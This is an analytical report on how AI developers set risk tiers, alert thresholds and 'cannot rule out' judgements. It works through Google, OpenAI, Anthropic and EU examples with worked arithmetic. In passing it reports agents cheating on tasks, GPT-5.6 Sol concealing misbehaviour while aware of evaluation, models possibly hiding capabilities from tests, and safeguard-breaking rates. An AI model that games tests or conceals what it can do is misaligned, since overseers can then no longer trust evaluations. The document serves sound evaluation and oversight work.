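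The prescribed responses are also weaker than they seem. The 18 models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, and the laboratory cannot make any of these companies restrict a model, so a "yellow" rating is only advice to them. They might not agree with it either, given that OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own tiers three months earlier.

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added 17 harder scenarios to its test of autonomous cyberattacks. Strong models need hard tests, but the change makes the colour ratings harder to compare between editions. If a model line moves from green to yellow, readers need to know whether the models or the scenarios changed.

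In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) apply red and yellow lines to models whose weights anyone can download. They argue that developers should set the triggers more conservatively for these models. A developer cannot recall published weights or monitor their use, and users can remove the safeguards, so a given capability is more likely to lead to misuse. This is a good reason for caution, but it can put two equally capable models in different tiers because only one has public weights. A single successful attack would do the same harm with either model, so the difference in tier reflects only a difference in the likelihood of misuse.

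### Grades that depend on a reference model

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, defines its tiers much more precisely. Its AILuminate benchmark (2024) measures how often a chat system's responses violate a set of safety rules and converts that rate into one of five grades. A system is Excellent if fewer than 0.1% of its responses violate the rules. The other grades compare its rate with that of a reference built from small, openly available models. A system is Very Good if its rate is less than half the reference rate, Good if it is up to 1.5 times that rate, Fair if up to three times, and Poor if higher.

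Suppose the reference rate is 2%. A system with a rate of 2.5% gets Good, because its rate is 1.25 times the reference. If MLCommons later replaced the reference with a better one at 1%, the same system would get Fair. If every system's rate doubled, including the reference's, most of them would keep their grades.

A relative grade helps a customer choose between current products, but it is much less helpful for deciding whether any of them is safe enough, because "Good" means only that a system does about as well as the reference. The grade also combines many kinds of violation, and no one is required to act on it.

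### Rates without grades

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* avoids some of these problems by publishing rates for each model on each test. In early December 2026 its newest reports included these results:

| Model | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt | Runs in which an agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
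| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |

Readers can use these numbers to set their own limit, track a model line across releases, or see that two models in the same tier are not equally robust. They can also estimate how often repeated attempts would succeed. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would break Astra's biological safeguards about a quarter of the time and Neon's almost half the time. Real attackers learn from their failures, so a determined one might succeed considerably more often.

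Readers can't tell from the 6.2% rate how severe a typical break is, such as whether it yields a textbook fact or a working method. They also can't check the test questions, which Gray Swan keeps private so that they stay out of training data. Nor can a hospital or a ministry tell from the figure what rate would be too high.

Gray Swan sorts its tests into "catastrophic" and "general" risks, which is a coarse way to mark severity. It puts its measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks under loss of control, so cheating counts as catastrophic alongside biological weapons. Cheating could be an early sign of something much worse, but an agent that fakes a test result and a model that helps with a pathogen are very different problems for the people who have to respond now.

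A report could give both a severity tier, which describes the harm one failure could cause, and a rate, which shows how often failures happen. Readers could then see when a rare failure is grave or a common one is trivial.

### How tiers can rank risks in the wrong order

Many organisations instead combine severity and likelihood in a single tier, using a grid called a risk matrix. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) shows that a matrix can give a higher rating to a smaller risk, and that its ratings can be worse than random when more severe problems are less likely.

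In a hypothetical risk matrix, a problem is "likely" if it has at least a 10% chance of occurring within a year, and "large" if it would cost at least $1 million. A problem that is both likely and large is High, one that is only likely or only large is Medium, and one that is neither is Low.

| Problem | Chance in a year | Cost if it occurs | Expected cost | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records leak | 11% | $1.1 million | $121,000 | High |
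| Attack on a payment network | 9% | $500 million | $45 million | Medium |
| Wrong refunds | 90% | $900,000 | $810,000 | Medium |
| Confidential contract leaks | 1% | $1.1 million | $11,000 | Medium |
| Bad advice to customers | 9% | $900,000 | $81,000 | Low |

The Medium tier includes one problem with an expected cost of $11,000 and another with an expected cost of $45 million, about 4,000 times as much. The attack on the payment network is by far the largest risk, yet it is in a lower tier than the leak of customer records. The bad advice has over seven times the expected cost of the leaked contract but is a tier below it. Of the ten possible pairs of problems, the tiers put four in the right order, three in the wrong order and leave three tied.

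Small changes near tier boundaries matter too much. If the chance of bad advice rose from 9% to 11% and its cost rose from $900,000 to $1.1 million, the problem would jump from Low to High, although its expected cost would rise by only about half. But the cost of the payment-network attack could double without changing its tier.

The example exaggerates these faults on purpose. Real matrices usually have more rows and columns, which makes the errors smaller but does not remove them. Expected cost may also be the wrong measure, since a society may reasonably fear one catastrophe more than many small losses that add up to the same amount. By that standard, the matrix in the example is even worse, because it puts the one potential catastrophe in the middle tier.

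Developers' capability tiers can combine likelihood and severity, as risk matrices do. OpenAI's High level for biology describes a greater likelihood and frequency of attacks with known agents, while its Critical level describes a new kind of attack that could kill millions. If a model moved from High to Critical, the worst harm it could cause would have changed, but a reader could not infer that an attack had become more likely.

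### The colours of nuclear inspection findings

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) colour-codes the faults its inspectors find at power plants. For most faults in a reactor's safety equipment, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the core.

| Colour | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | Usual response to a single finding |
|---|---|---|
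| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | The plant corrects the fault under routine inspection |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | The NRC adds an inspection |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | The NRC adds a broader inspection |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | The NRC adds its most extensive inspection |

Suppose a broken pump raises the chance of core damage by 40 in a million for each year it stays broken. If the plant repairs it after three days, the added risk is about 0.3 in a million and the finding is green. After 30 days, the added risk is about 3 in a million and the finding is white. After 120 days, it is about 13 in a million and the finding is yellow. The fault is the same in each case, so the difference in added risk comes entirely from the delay.

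This scheme has a stated harm, numerical boundaries and a different response for each colour. It also avoids the reversals in the invented matrix because it ranks findings by a single quantity, the added risk of core damage. If the estimates are right, a yellow finding always added more of that risk than a white one. However, two findings with nearly equal risk can still get different colours if they fall on either side of a boundary, and two findings within the white or yellow band can differ in risk by up to tenfold. The NRC relies more on set criteria and judgement for subjects such as security and emergency planning, where this calculation does not work well.

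The NRC can calculate such small chances because engineers have models of each plant that trace how failures of pumps, valves and power supplies could combine to damage the core. They also have decades of records on how often those parts fail. AI evaluators have no comparable models or records. To estimate the yearly risk of a biological attack with a model's help, they would need to know how many people will try, how often the model will give them decisive help, and how often attempts with that help will succeed. If each of these estimates spans a tenfold range, their product could span a thousandfold range, wide enough to stretch from green to red.

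Incident records are too short to narrow this down. One serious incident in a year of records would be consistent with a true average of one every 40 years or five a year. Unlike pumps, attackers also adapt to safeguards, and developers often replace a model before anyone has collected much data on it.

### What the Oxford meeting proposed

Caputo and colleagues nevertheless recommend numerical tiers, in the form "X% chance of Y harm", wherever evaluators can produce usable estimates. In their illustration, society might tolerate a fairly insignificant harm that is 85% likely, or a serious one that is 1% likely, but not the same harms at 95% and 5%. If the tiers follow expected harm, these figures imply that the serious harm is between 17 and 95 times as bad as the insignificant one. Publishing the numbers lets the public see that judgement and dispute it. The memo argues that public deliberation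 and governments, not companies, should settle how much risk is acceptable.

The memo suggests starting with cybersecurity. Organisations already report many attacks, which gives a baseline, and minor harms from AI should appear before major ones because models will exploit the easier weaknesses first. This second expectation depends on capability growing gradually enough for people to notice the minor harms in time. The memo proposes that governments provide other inputs, such as what malicious groups can and intend to do, because companies are badly placed to find out.

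Caputo and colleagues would define tiers by scenarios when they can't use numbers. The top tier would be a harmful scenario that had fully occurred, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it. If scenarios don't work either, they would define tiers by capabilities, roughly as OpenAI and Google do now. This order of preference seems right, but scenario tiers would have to describe the partial versions precisely enough for two evaluators to agree on them. Otherwise evaluators could interpret the tiers differently, as they can with "significant" and "severe".

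The memo also proposes a safety buffer below each boundary, so that measurement error does not put a borderline model in too low a tier. It works like a guard band, but developers would make it wider for the more dangerous tiers and would need stronger evidence to shrink it. They would also classify a model repeatedly, from before training until after release. If someone found a new way past a released model's safeguards, for instance, the developer would re-estimate the risk and might have to move the model up a tier, even though its weights had not changed.

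## Timing: warning that a limit may be crossed before the next test

A severity tier does not show how much time a developer has to prepare. Suppose two models are just below a tier boundary. One belongs to a model line whose capability doubles every few months, and the other to a line that has stalled. Both get the same tier, but only the first model's developer needs to start building safeguards now. Google uses *alert thresholds* to mark that difference.

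### How Google's alert threshold works

Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test its frontier models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. It also aimed to test them after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning can add capability with little extra compute, so a schedule based only on compute could miss those gains. It planned to set the warning level far enough below the Critical Capability Level (CCL) to leave a "safety buffer" for the time between tests.

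Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the term "alert threshold" and dropped both figures. The company now intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might be an exceptional improvement over its predecessors.

Google's text of April 2026 sets out a longer process:

1. When a round of fine-tuning ends, Google compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed, using facts such as its size and its scores on general benchmarks.
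2. If the new version looks stronger, Google may run light versions of its danger tests to confirm that the model is still below the relevant levels.
3. If the gain could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risk, Google runs a full assessment, as it does for a new frontier model.
4. If the model reaches an alert threshold, Google works out how close it is to the CCL, analyses the risk and prepares a response plan.

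This process sensibly responds to changes in the model, but it gives no interval between full assessments, so a reader who learns that a model might reach a CCL "before the next assessment" cannot tell whether that means three months or a year. The glossary also describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than CCLs, which is much too small a gap if capability doubles every few months.

The consequences of an alert have become less definite too. In 2024, Google DeepMind promised a hold or extra measures if safeguards were not ready. In 2025, it said its response plan "may" include a hold. The 2026 passage on response plans does not mention a hold, although Google must still judge the remaining risk acceptable before an external release.

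### Close to a limit, or less harmful

An alert, such as Shanghai AI Lab's yellow line, means that a model may soon cross a limit. The developer then needs stronger safeguards by a certain date, and might build them in the meantime. A lower tier, such as Google's Tracked Capability Level, means that the model has already reached a less harmful level of capability, so the developer needs proportionate safeguards now.

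Google has moved one of its capability levels from the CCLs to the TCLs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February, treated a certain level of stealth and situational awareness as an exploratory CCL and reported that the model was below the alert threshold for that level. Two months later, Google defined a TCL in almost identical terms. Google now promises alert thresholds only for CCLs. It still tests how close models are to a TCL, but it no longer commits to a set warning level for this one.

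### Calculating an alert threshold

If a capability grows exponentially, evaluators can calculate the alert threshold with a short formula:

A = L / 2^(T/D + m)

A is the alert threshold, L is the limit, T is the time to the next test, D is the doubling time, and m is a safety margin in doublings. T/D is the expected number of doublings before the next test. If m is 0, a model line at A today would reach L on the day of that test.

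Evaluators often measure a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. Suppose the limit is 16-hour tasks, the next test is six months away, and the margin is zero. The three doubling times below are within the range of published estimates for software tasks.

| Doubling time | Doublings before the next test | Alert threshold |
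|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.86 | 8.8 hours |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 5.7 hours |
| 89 days | 2.05 | 3.9 hours |

Suppose a model can complete 8-hour tasks, one doubling below the limit. If the doubling time is seven months, the line will reach the limit in seven months, a month after the next test. The model is below the 8.8-hour threshold, so the evaluators give no warning. If the doubling time is four months, the line will reach the limit two months before the test. The model is then above the threshold, which is 5.7 hours, so the evaluators give a warning.

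Two evaluators could therefore measure the same 8 hours and disagree about whether to issue an alert, even if both ran the test correctly. Readers can check an alert only if the report gives the assumed growth rate. They can later test a claim such as "The model completes 8-hour tasks, and we expect its successors to reach 16 hours in four months because the length has been doubling every four months." If the claim turns out to be wrong, they can see whether the error was in the measurement or the rate.

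The margin m allows for measurement error. If outsiders with better prompts could get the same model to complete tasks 1.5 times as long, the evaluators' result is about 0.6 doublings too low. With a doubling time of four months, setting m to 0.6 lowers the threshold from 5.7 hours to 3.7.

Testing more often raises the threshold. If the next test were three months away, the threshold would be 9.5 hours at the same doubling time and with no margin. The developer would get fewer false alarms but would have to run twice as many tests.

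Many pre-failure findings do not involve a doubling time, but the same reasoning works. In the refund example, all the assistant's errors occur in long conversations, and the shop expects long conversations to grow from a tenth of its traffic to a third before the July test. If nothing else changes, the overall error rate will rise by a factor of 3.3, so the alert threshold is the 3% limit divided by 3.3, or 0.9%. The assistant's January rate of 1.2% is below the limit but above the alert threshold, so the report should give a pass with a warning. If traffic shifts steadily between January and May, the assistant will exceed its limit about two and a half months after the January test. A small check of long conversations in March could confirm the trend.

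### What maintenance engineers call the P–F interval

Maintenance engineers have long had to decide how often to inspect machines that deteriorate between visits. Their term *P–F interval* means the time from potential failure (P), when an inspector can first detect a developing fault, to functional failure (F), when the machine stops doing its job.

Suppose a worn bearing starts to vibrate noticeably eight weeks before it seizes. If mechanics check it every ten weeks, it could start vibrating and seize between two checks. If they check it every four weeks, they will find the vibration at least four weeks before the bearing seizes, which may be long enough to order and fit a new one. The time between inspections must therefore be shorter than the P–F interval (the time from the first detectable sign of a fault to the failure) by at least the time the repair takes.

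In an AI evaluation, P is the alert threshold and F is the limit. The formula with no margin makes the P–F interval as long as the gap between tests, which leaves no time for the repair. A line of models just below the threshold at one test would not trigger an alert, and by the next test it would already be at the limit. A developer that needs two months to build safeguards should add those two months to T. In the example with a four-month doubling time, this lowers the threshold from 5.7 hours to 4 hours.

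The comparison is useful for setting a schedule, but it is inexact. Unlike a bearing, a model's weights do not wear out with use. A capability alert is usually a forecast about the next version or a successor, so a customer who keeps the old model may never face the problem. The developer can also delay the successor, an option the mechanic does not have.

Capability can also jump between model versions, whereas a bearing wears gradually, so a single new version may pass both the alert threshold and the limit. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a jump between two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The institute tests whether models can carry out a long attack on a simulated company network on their own. The later checkpoint completed one of these networks, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts.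 No model had completed it before, including the earlier checkpoint.

New tools can have a similar effect without changing the model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models in a basic setup with agents that use the best outside scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and divide up a task). In late 2024, the best agents' average success rate on a software benchmark was almost 40% higher than that of the best models in the basic setup. The gap has since narrowed. If someone publishes a better scaffold the day after a test, the P–F interval could shrink that day.

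Mechanics can learn the P–F interval by watching many similar bearings fail, but AI evaluators have to estimate their rate from a few models. Recent estimates have not stayed accurate for long.

### How estimates of the rate have moved

In its trends report, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. It called this an upper bound on the doubling time, so progress was probably at least that fast. In February 2026, three months after making the estimate, it calculated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. The institute said it was unclear whether this was a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

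In the example with a 16-hour limit and six months to the next test, the alert threshold is 9.5 hours if the doubling time is eight months and 6.6 hours if it is 4.7 months. A model that could complete 8-hour tasks would have triggered an alert in February but not in November 2025. An evaluator who treated the eight-month doubling time as an upper bound would have set a lower threshold from the start.

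Part of the fall from 8 to 4.7 months may come from the choice of period. The first estimate used results from early 2023 onward, while the second starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar difference within a single study. The AI safety research firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. An evaluator should therefore give the period along with the rate. For a forecast of the next six months, the recent period is probably the better guide, though it contains fewer models.

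The UK institute acknowledges weaknesses in its figures. It timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. It also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, so its results understate what models can do with a larger budget. But the pre-Mythos trend doesn't depend on any single model, because leaving any one out still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The institute also calculated a doubling time for software tasks using data collected by METR, a research non-profit. The result was 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

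The newest models are near the top of what these tests can measure. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. Evaluators couldn't use these tasks to show that a model had reached a 16-hour limit, because none of them is that long. An alert threshold of about 6 hours would still be within the tests' range, which is another advantage of setting the threshold well below the limit. But once models solve nearly every task, evaluators can no longer estimate how far above the threshold the models are, and they need harder tests to estimate how much time is left before a model reaches the limit.

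### Google's cyber alert from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google's alert about help with high-impact cyberattacks has lasted through several models. Google's main evidence comes from 12 hard challenges set at the level of an experienced professional.

| Model | Date of report | Hard challenges solved | Alert threshold | CCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mid-2025 | 6 of 12 | Reached | Not reached |
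| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 4 of 12 | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 11 of 12, and 0 of 13 in a newer set | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No count given | Reached | Not reached |

The first warning, in the technical report *Gemini 2.5*, was fairly informative about timing and the company's response. Google thought revisions "in the next few months" might reach the CCL, so it planned to test more often and sped up its work on safeguards. It did not say how likely this was or what rate of progress it had assumed.

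The warning is hard to check afterwards. By February 2026, at least seven months later, Google still had not found a model at the CCL, but that does not refute a claim that something was "possible". Google had also redefined the CCL, so a model could meet one definition and not the other. The mid-2025 definition required a model to cut the cost or resources needed for an attack at least tenfold. By November, the definition required that the model's help would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale.

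The test also had little room left to measure improvement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 challenges. It used an unintended shortcut in two of these, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly. Google had already prepared 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete attack, and the model solved none of them from start to finish. The old challenges showed that the alert still applied, but a reader who saw only that result might have thought the model was very near the CCL. The new challenges showed that it was below the CCL.

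The counts are also not quite comparable. Google treats a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. It made 30 to 50 attempts per challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but later reported a range of 10 to 200, depending on the model and the difficulty. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts at a challenge, it has a 55% chance of solving it in 40 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. Some of the rise from 6 to 11 could therefore come from extra attempts, though probably not all.

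For capabilities without an alert, Google relies on the safety buffer. The Google DeepMind card for Gemini 3.1 Pro explains that if a model is below an alert threshold, the company can assume that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the CCL. This is a strong assumption, and a 2025 case shows that the buffer can be small. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) announced the first alert for CBRN threats, but also said that Google needed more study to determine whether the model had already reached the CCL. The alert therefore gave the company no assured lead time, and it added safeguards at once as a precaution. It later concluded that the model had not reached the CCL.

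Google rightly gave Deep Think a full evaluation instead of waiting for a scheduled round, because the model differed exceptionally from earlier versions of Gemini 2.5. It used a lighter check for Gemini 3 Pro, running its full CBRN tests on an earlier version and then limited extra tests on the final one, which gave no sign that it needed to repeat the full set.

Google's results on AI research would be more useful if the company stated its alert threshold beside the scores. Google uses RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks on which a good human-written solution scores 1. Deep Think averaged 0.96, Gemini 3 Pro 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.27. All were below the alert threshold, which Google has set above human performance because the tasks are short and need little context. Without the threshold's value, readers can see that scores are rising but can't judge whether the next model will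 reach it or whether that will take several more models.

### Moving the threshold after a model reaches it

An alert does not always lead to stronger safeguards. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the CCL, its 2026 text allows the response plan to include updating the alert threshold, which would usually mean raising the threshold. For models "quite distant" from a CCL, the 2025 version instead gave the example of extra assessments to show when the models might need stronger safeguards.

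There are good reasons to allow such a change. Evaluators choose an alert threshold before they know how fast models will improve or how well a test will track real danger. If Google had set a threshold of 5.7 hours on the assumption of a four-month doubling time, and good evidence then pointed to seven months, 8.8 hours would be the right threshold. Keeping it at 5.7 would produce alerts that staff learn to ignore. A test can also turn out to be too easy, as Gemini 3 Pro's results on the two sets of cyber challenges suggest. The text also lets Google lower the threshold when progress is faster than expected.

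The objection to the clause is that Google decides for itself after seeing the result, whereas ILAC expects laboratories to settle the rule before they measure. Google does not define "distant", and a company close to a product launch has an obvious reason to interpret the word generously. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework more generally for relying on internal judgement. The framework does not specify who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or when outside experts must take part.

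If a model reaches an alert threshold but is still described as far from the CCL, either the threshold was too low or the description is wrong. Outsiders would want to know which, but the clause does not require Google to tell them.

The CBRN alert shows how an alert can disappear without any sign that the models have become weaker. Deep Think reached it in August 2025. In November, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it under a revised framework, which the company considered better matched to real-world harm. Yet Gemini 3 Pro scored better than Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and showed no significant change on another, which tests virology troubleshooting. The new definition may well be better, since factual knowledge is a poor measure of whether someone could carry out an attack. Google also disclosed the change and kept its safeguards in place. But it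 did not say whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old threshold, so readers cannot separate the effect of the new model from that of the new definition.

On balance, a developer should be able to correct a bad threshold as long as it publishes the old and new values, the reason for the change, and the latest model's result against both values. Without these disclosures, a developer could too easily avoid an inconvenient alert by changing the threshold.

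### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) addresses several of these gaps. It is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google has signed the code.

Under the Code, signatories should include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainty about the risk, the tests and the safeguards. The Code's examples include capabilities that improve after the assessment, which T/D represents in the formula, and tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, which m would cover. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be. Google's 2026 text also mentions later improvements in capability, but only as something its assessment of the remaining risk "could" take into account.

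The Code also requires signatories that define risk tiers to estimate when they expect to have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. This forecast is close to what readers would need to check an alert, but it goes into the developer's safety framework, which the developer submits to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. It also covers only the next tier, so it would not show a failure rate rising within the current one.

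Between full evaluations, signatories must run lighter tests at trigger points they set in advance. A trigger could be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model or what tools it has. They must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed. If capability doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold in six months, so the lighter tests matter more than the six-monthly update when a risk is growing quickly.

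The list includes more triggers than Google's 2024 schedule, which depended only on compute and fine-tuning. If the shop let its assistant pay refunds directly, a trigger based on tools would require a new test, but Google's schedule would not, because neither compute nor fine-tuning would have changed.

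## Confidence: what "cannot rule out" tells a reader

An alert threshold is only useful if evaluators can tell whether a model has reached it. Google at first could not tell with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Developers now often express this kind of doubt by writing that they "cannot rule out" a capability. The phrase describes their evidence, but readers can easily mistake it for a description of the model.

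Three different claims may lie behind it:

- *Reached*: the model has the capability that defines the level.
- *Not ruled out*: the tests could not show that the model lacks the capability.
- *Precaution*: the developer applies the safeguards for that level whether or not the model needs them.

Suppose the shop tests a new version of its refund assistant in only 50 conversations and finds one refund that the customer was not owed. The true rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.4% to 10%, so the shop cannot rule out that the assistant breaches the 3% limit, but it hasn't shown a breach either. The manager might still ask a clerk to approve every refund until there are more results. That precaution would be sensible even if later tests put the rate at 1%.

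### Why tests stop ruling things out

Easy tests are good at ruling a capability out. A model that fails basic questions about viruses probably can't guide a novice through making one. Passing shows much less, and once models pass every easy test, the results fit a dangerous model and a harmless one about equally well. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that every model it compared on 350 questions about fixing virology experiments beat the average human score of 40%, including the much older GPT-4o.

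Evaluators then need harder tests or have to rely more on judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerns the automation of AI research. But it said that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessments than it would like. So it also published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage. Another developer with the same evidence might have written "cannot rule out".

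Low scores can also be weaker evidence of safety when a model recognises that it is being tested, because it may behave better than usual or hide what it can do. METR (2026) observed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. The model also cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but did so fairly openly, and METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported this. METR would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection.

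### What a flag does to the probability

Suppose that 10% of new models have some dangerous capability. A test flags 95% of the models that have it and 40% of those that don't. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capability | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Lacks the capability | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Total | 455 | 545 | 1,000 |

Of the 455 flagged models, 95 have the capability, so a flag raises the probability from 10% to about 21%. Only 5 of the 545 unflagged models have it, so the absence of a flag lowers the probability to about 1%. If the evaluators rule out a capability when its probability is below 5%, they can rule it out for every unflagged model. They have to write "cannot rule out" about every flagged model, although nearly four in five of those lack the capability.

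The starting probability matters as much as the test. A flag multiplies the odds that a model has the capability by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. The evaluators would write "cannot rule out" if a flag raised their estimate from 3% to about 7%, and they would write the same words if the previous model was already close and the flag raised their estimate from 50% to about 70%.

The same arithmetic shows that a flag is weak evidence once a test saturates. If models have improved so much that the test flags 99% of the capable ones and 90% of the rest, a flag raises the probability of the capability only from 10% to 11%. Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from the absence of a flag. If some capable models hide their ability, so that the test flags only 60% of capable models, a model without a flag still has a 7% chance of having the capability, and the evaluators have to write "cannot rule out"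 even when the test finds nothing.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, which were stronger than those for any earlier model. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 met the relevant threshold, the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

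Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold and was adding safeguards as a precaution, without claiming that it had. The precaution did not depend entirely on the test results, because the company had already decided, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, to protect its next most advanced model this way. It wanted to practise before the safeguards became necessary.

Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model needed the higher protections if it reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below it. "Reached" and "not ruled out" therefore led to the same protections, which may be why some readers struggled to tell them apart. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was "slightly confused" about how a model that reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic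 treated as if it had.

Anthropic used "cannot rule out" selectively. It ruled out the need for the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, for Opus 4, and found that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds. Because the company ruled things out elsewhere, readers could learn something from its doubt about Opus 4. It also promised to keep testing, and said it might remove the protections if it found that the model was below the threshold.

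### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology, the level it defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. It argued that earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that a series of small improvements could bring a model to that level even if no single one looked important. In the Bayesian example, this corresponds to starting from a probability well above 10%.

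The detailed results were mixed. SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that require searching the literature, and it answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. It did worse than o3 on two other sets, but the product had apparently changed during testing and was answering after one short step of reasoning, so those low scores could not rule much out. OpenAI also had seven experts try the agent for three to five hours each, and they rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They also thought that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills, and that some of the agent's mistakes could set back even semi-experienced people by months.

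A biosecurity specialist could use these details to form a rough estimate. The label "High" doesn't help with that, because OpenAI would have used the same label if the experts had been certain.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives the clearest account of how test results lead to "cannot rule out". OpenAI used past attacks that caused severe harm to identify three skills a model would need to be High in cybersecurity: finding advanced vulnerabilities, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It assigned each skill a test with a "canary" threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds.

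OpenAI describes doing very well on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High. Failing a test could therefore rule out High, as it had for earlier models, but passing all three could not establish it, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack. The tests work like the one in the Bayesian example, which nearly every capable model passes, along with many less capable ones.

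Three passes are better evidence than one, but how much better depends on how far the tests overlap. If the tests were independent and each had the error rates in the example, passing all three would raise a 10% probability to about 60%. If a model that passed one test always passed the others, the probability would stay at 21%. The real figure is probably between these, since models that are good at hacking tend to do well on all such tests. OpenAI did not estimate how often a model below High would pass all three.

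A change of wording can also exaggerate a change in the model. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional hacking challenges. It scored 90% on the consistency test, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex, a difference of about three successful attempts across 34 challenges with three attempts at each.

Three months earlier, OpenAI had stated plainly that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach High, and had predicted that models would cross the threshold "in the near future". A reader in February could not have told from "cannot rule out" whether that forecast had come true.

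### Astra, August and September 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It based this on expert assessments and a few days of preliminary tests. A model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

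OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began to monitor every use of the model with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of tasks were still on hold on 18 August. The company was by then saying that Astra "may" have critical capability, a claim no stronger than the one it had made eleven days earlier.

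On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced "cannot rule out" with "meets". Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in its training data. So OpenAI built a new set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. While working on them, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led exercises, it escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

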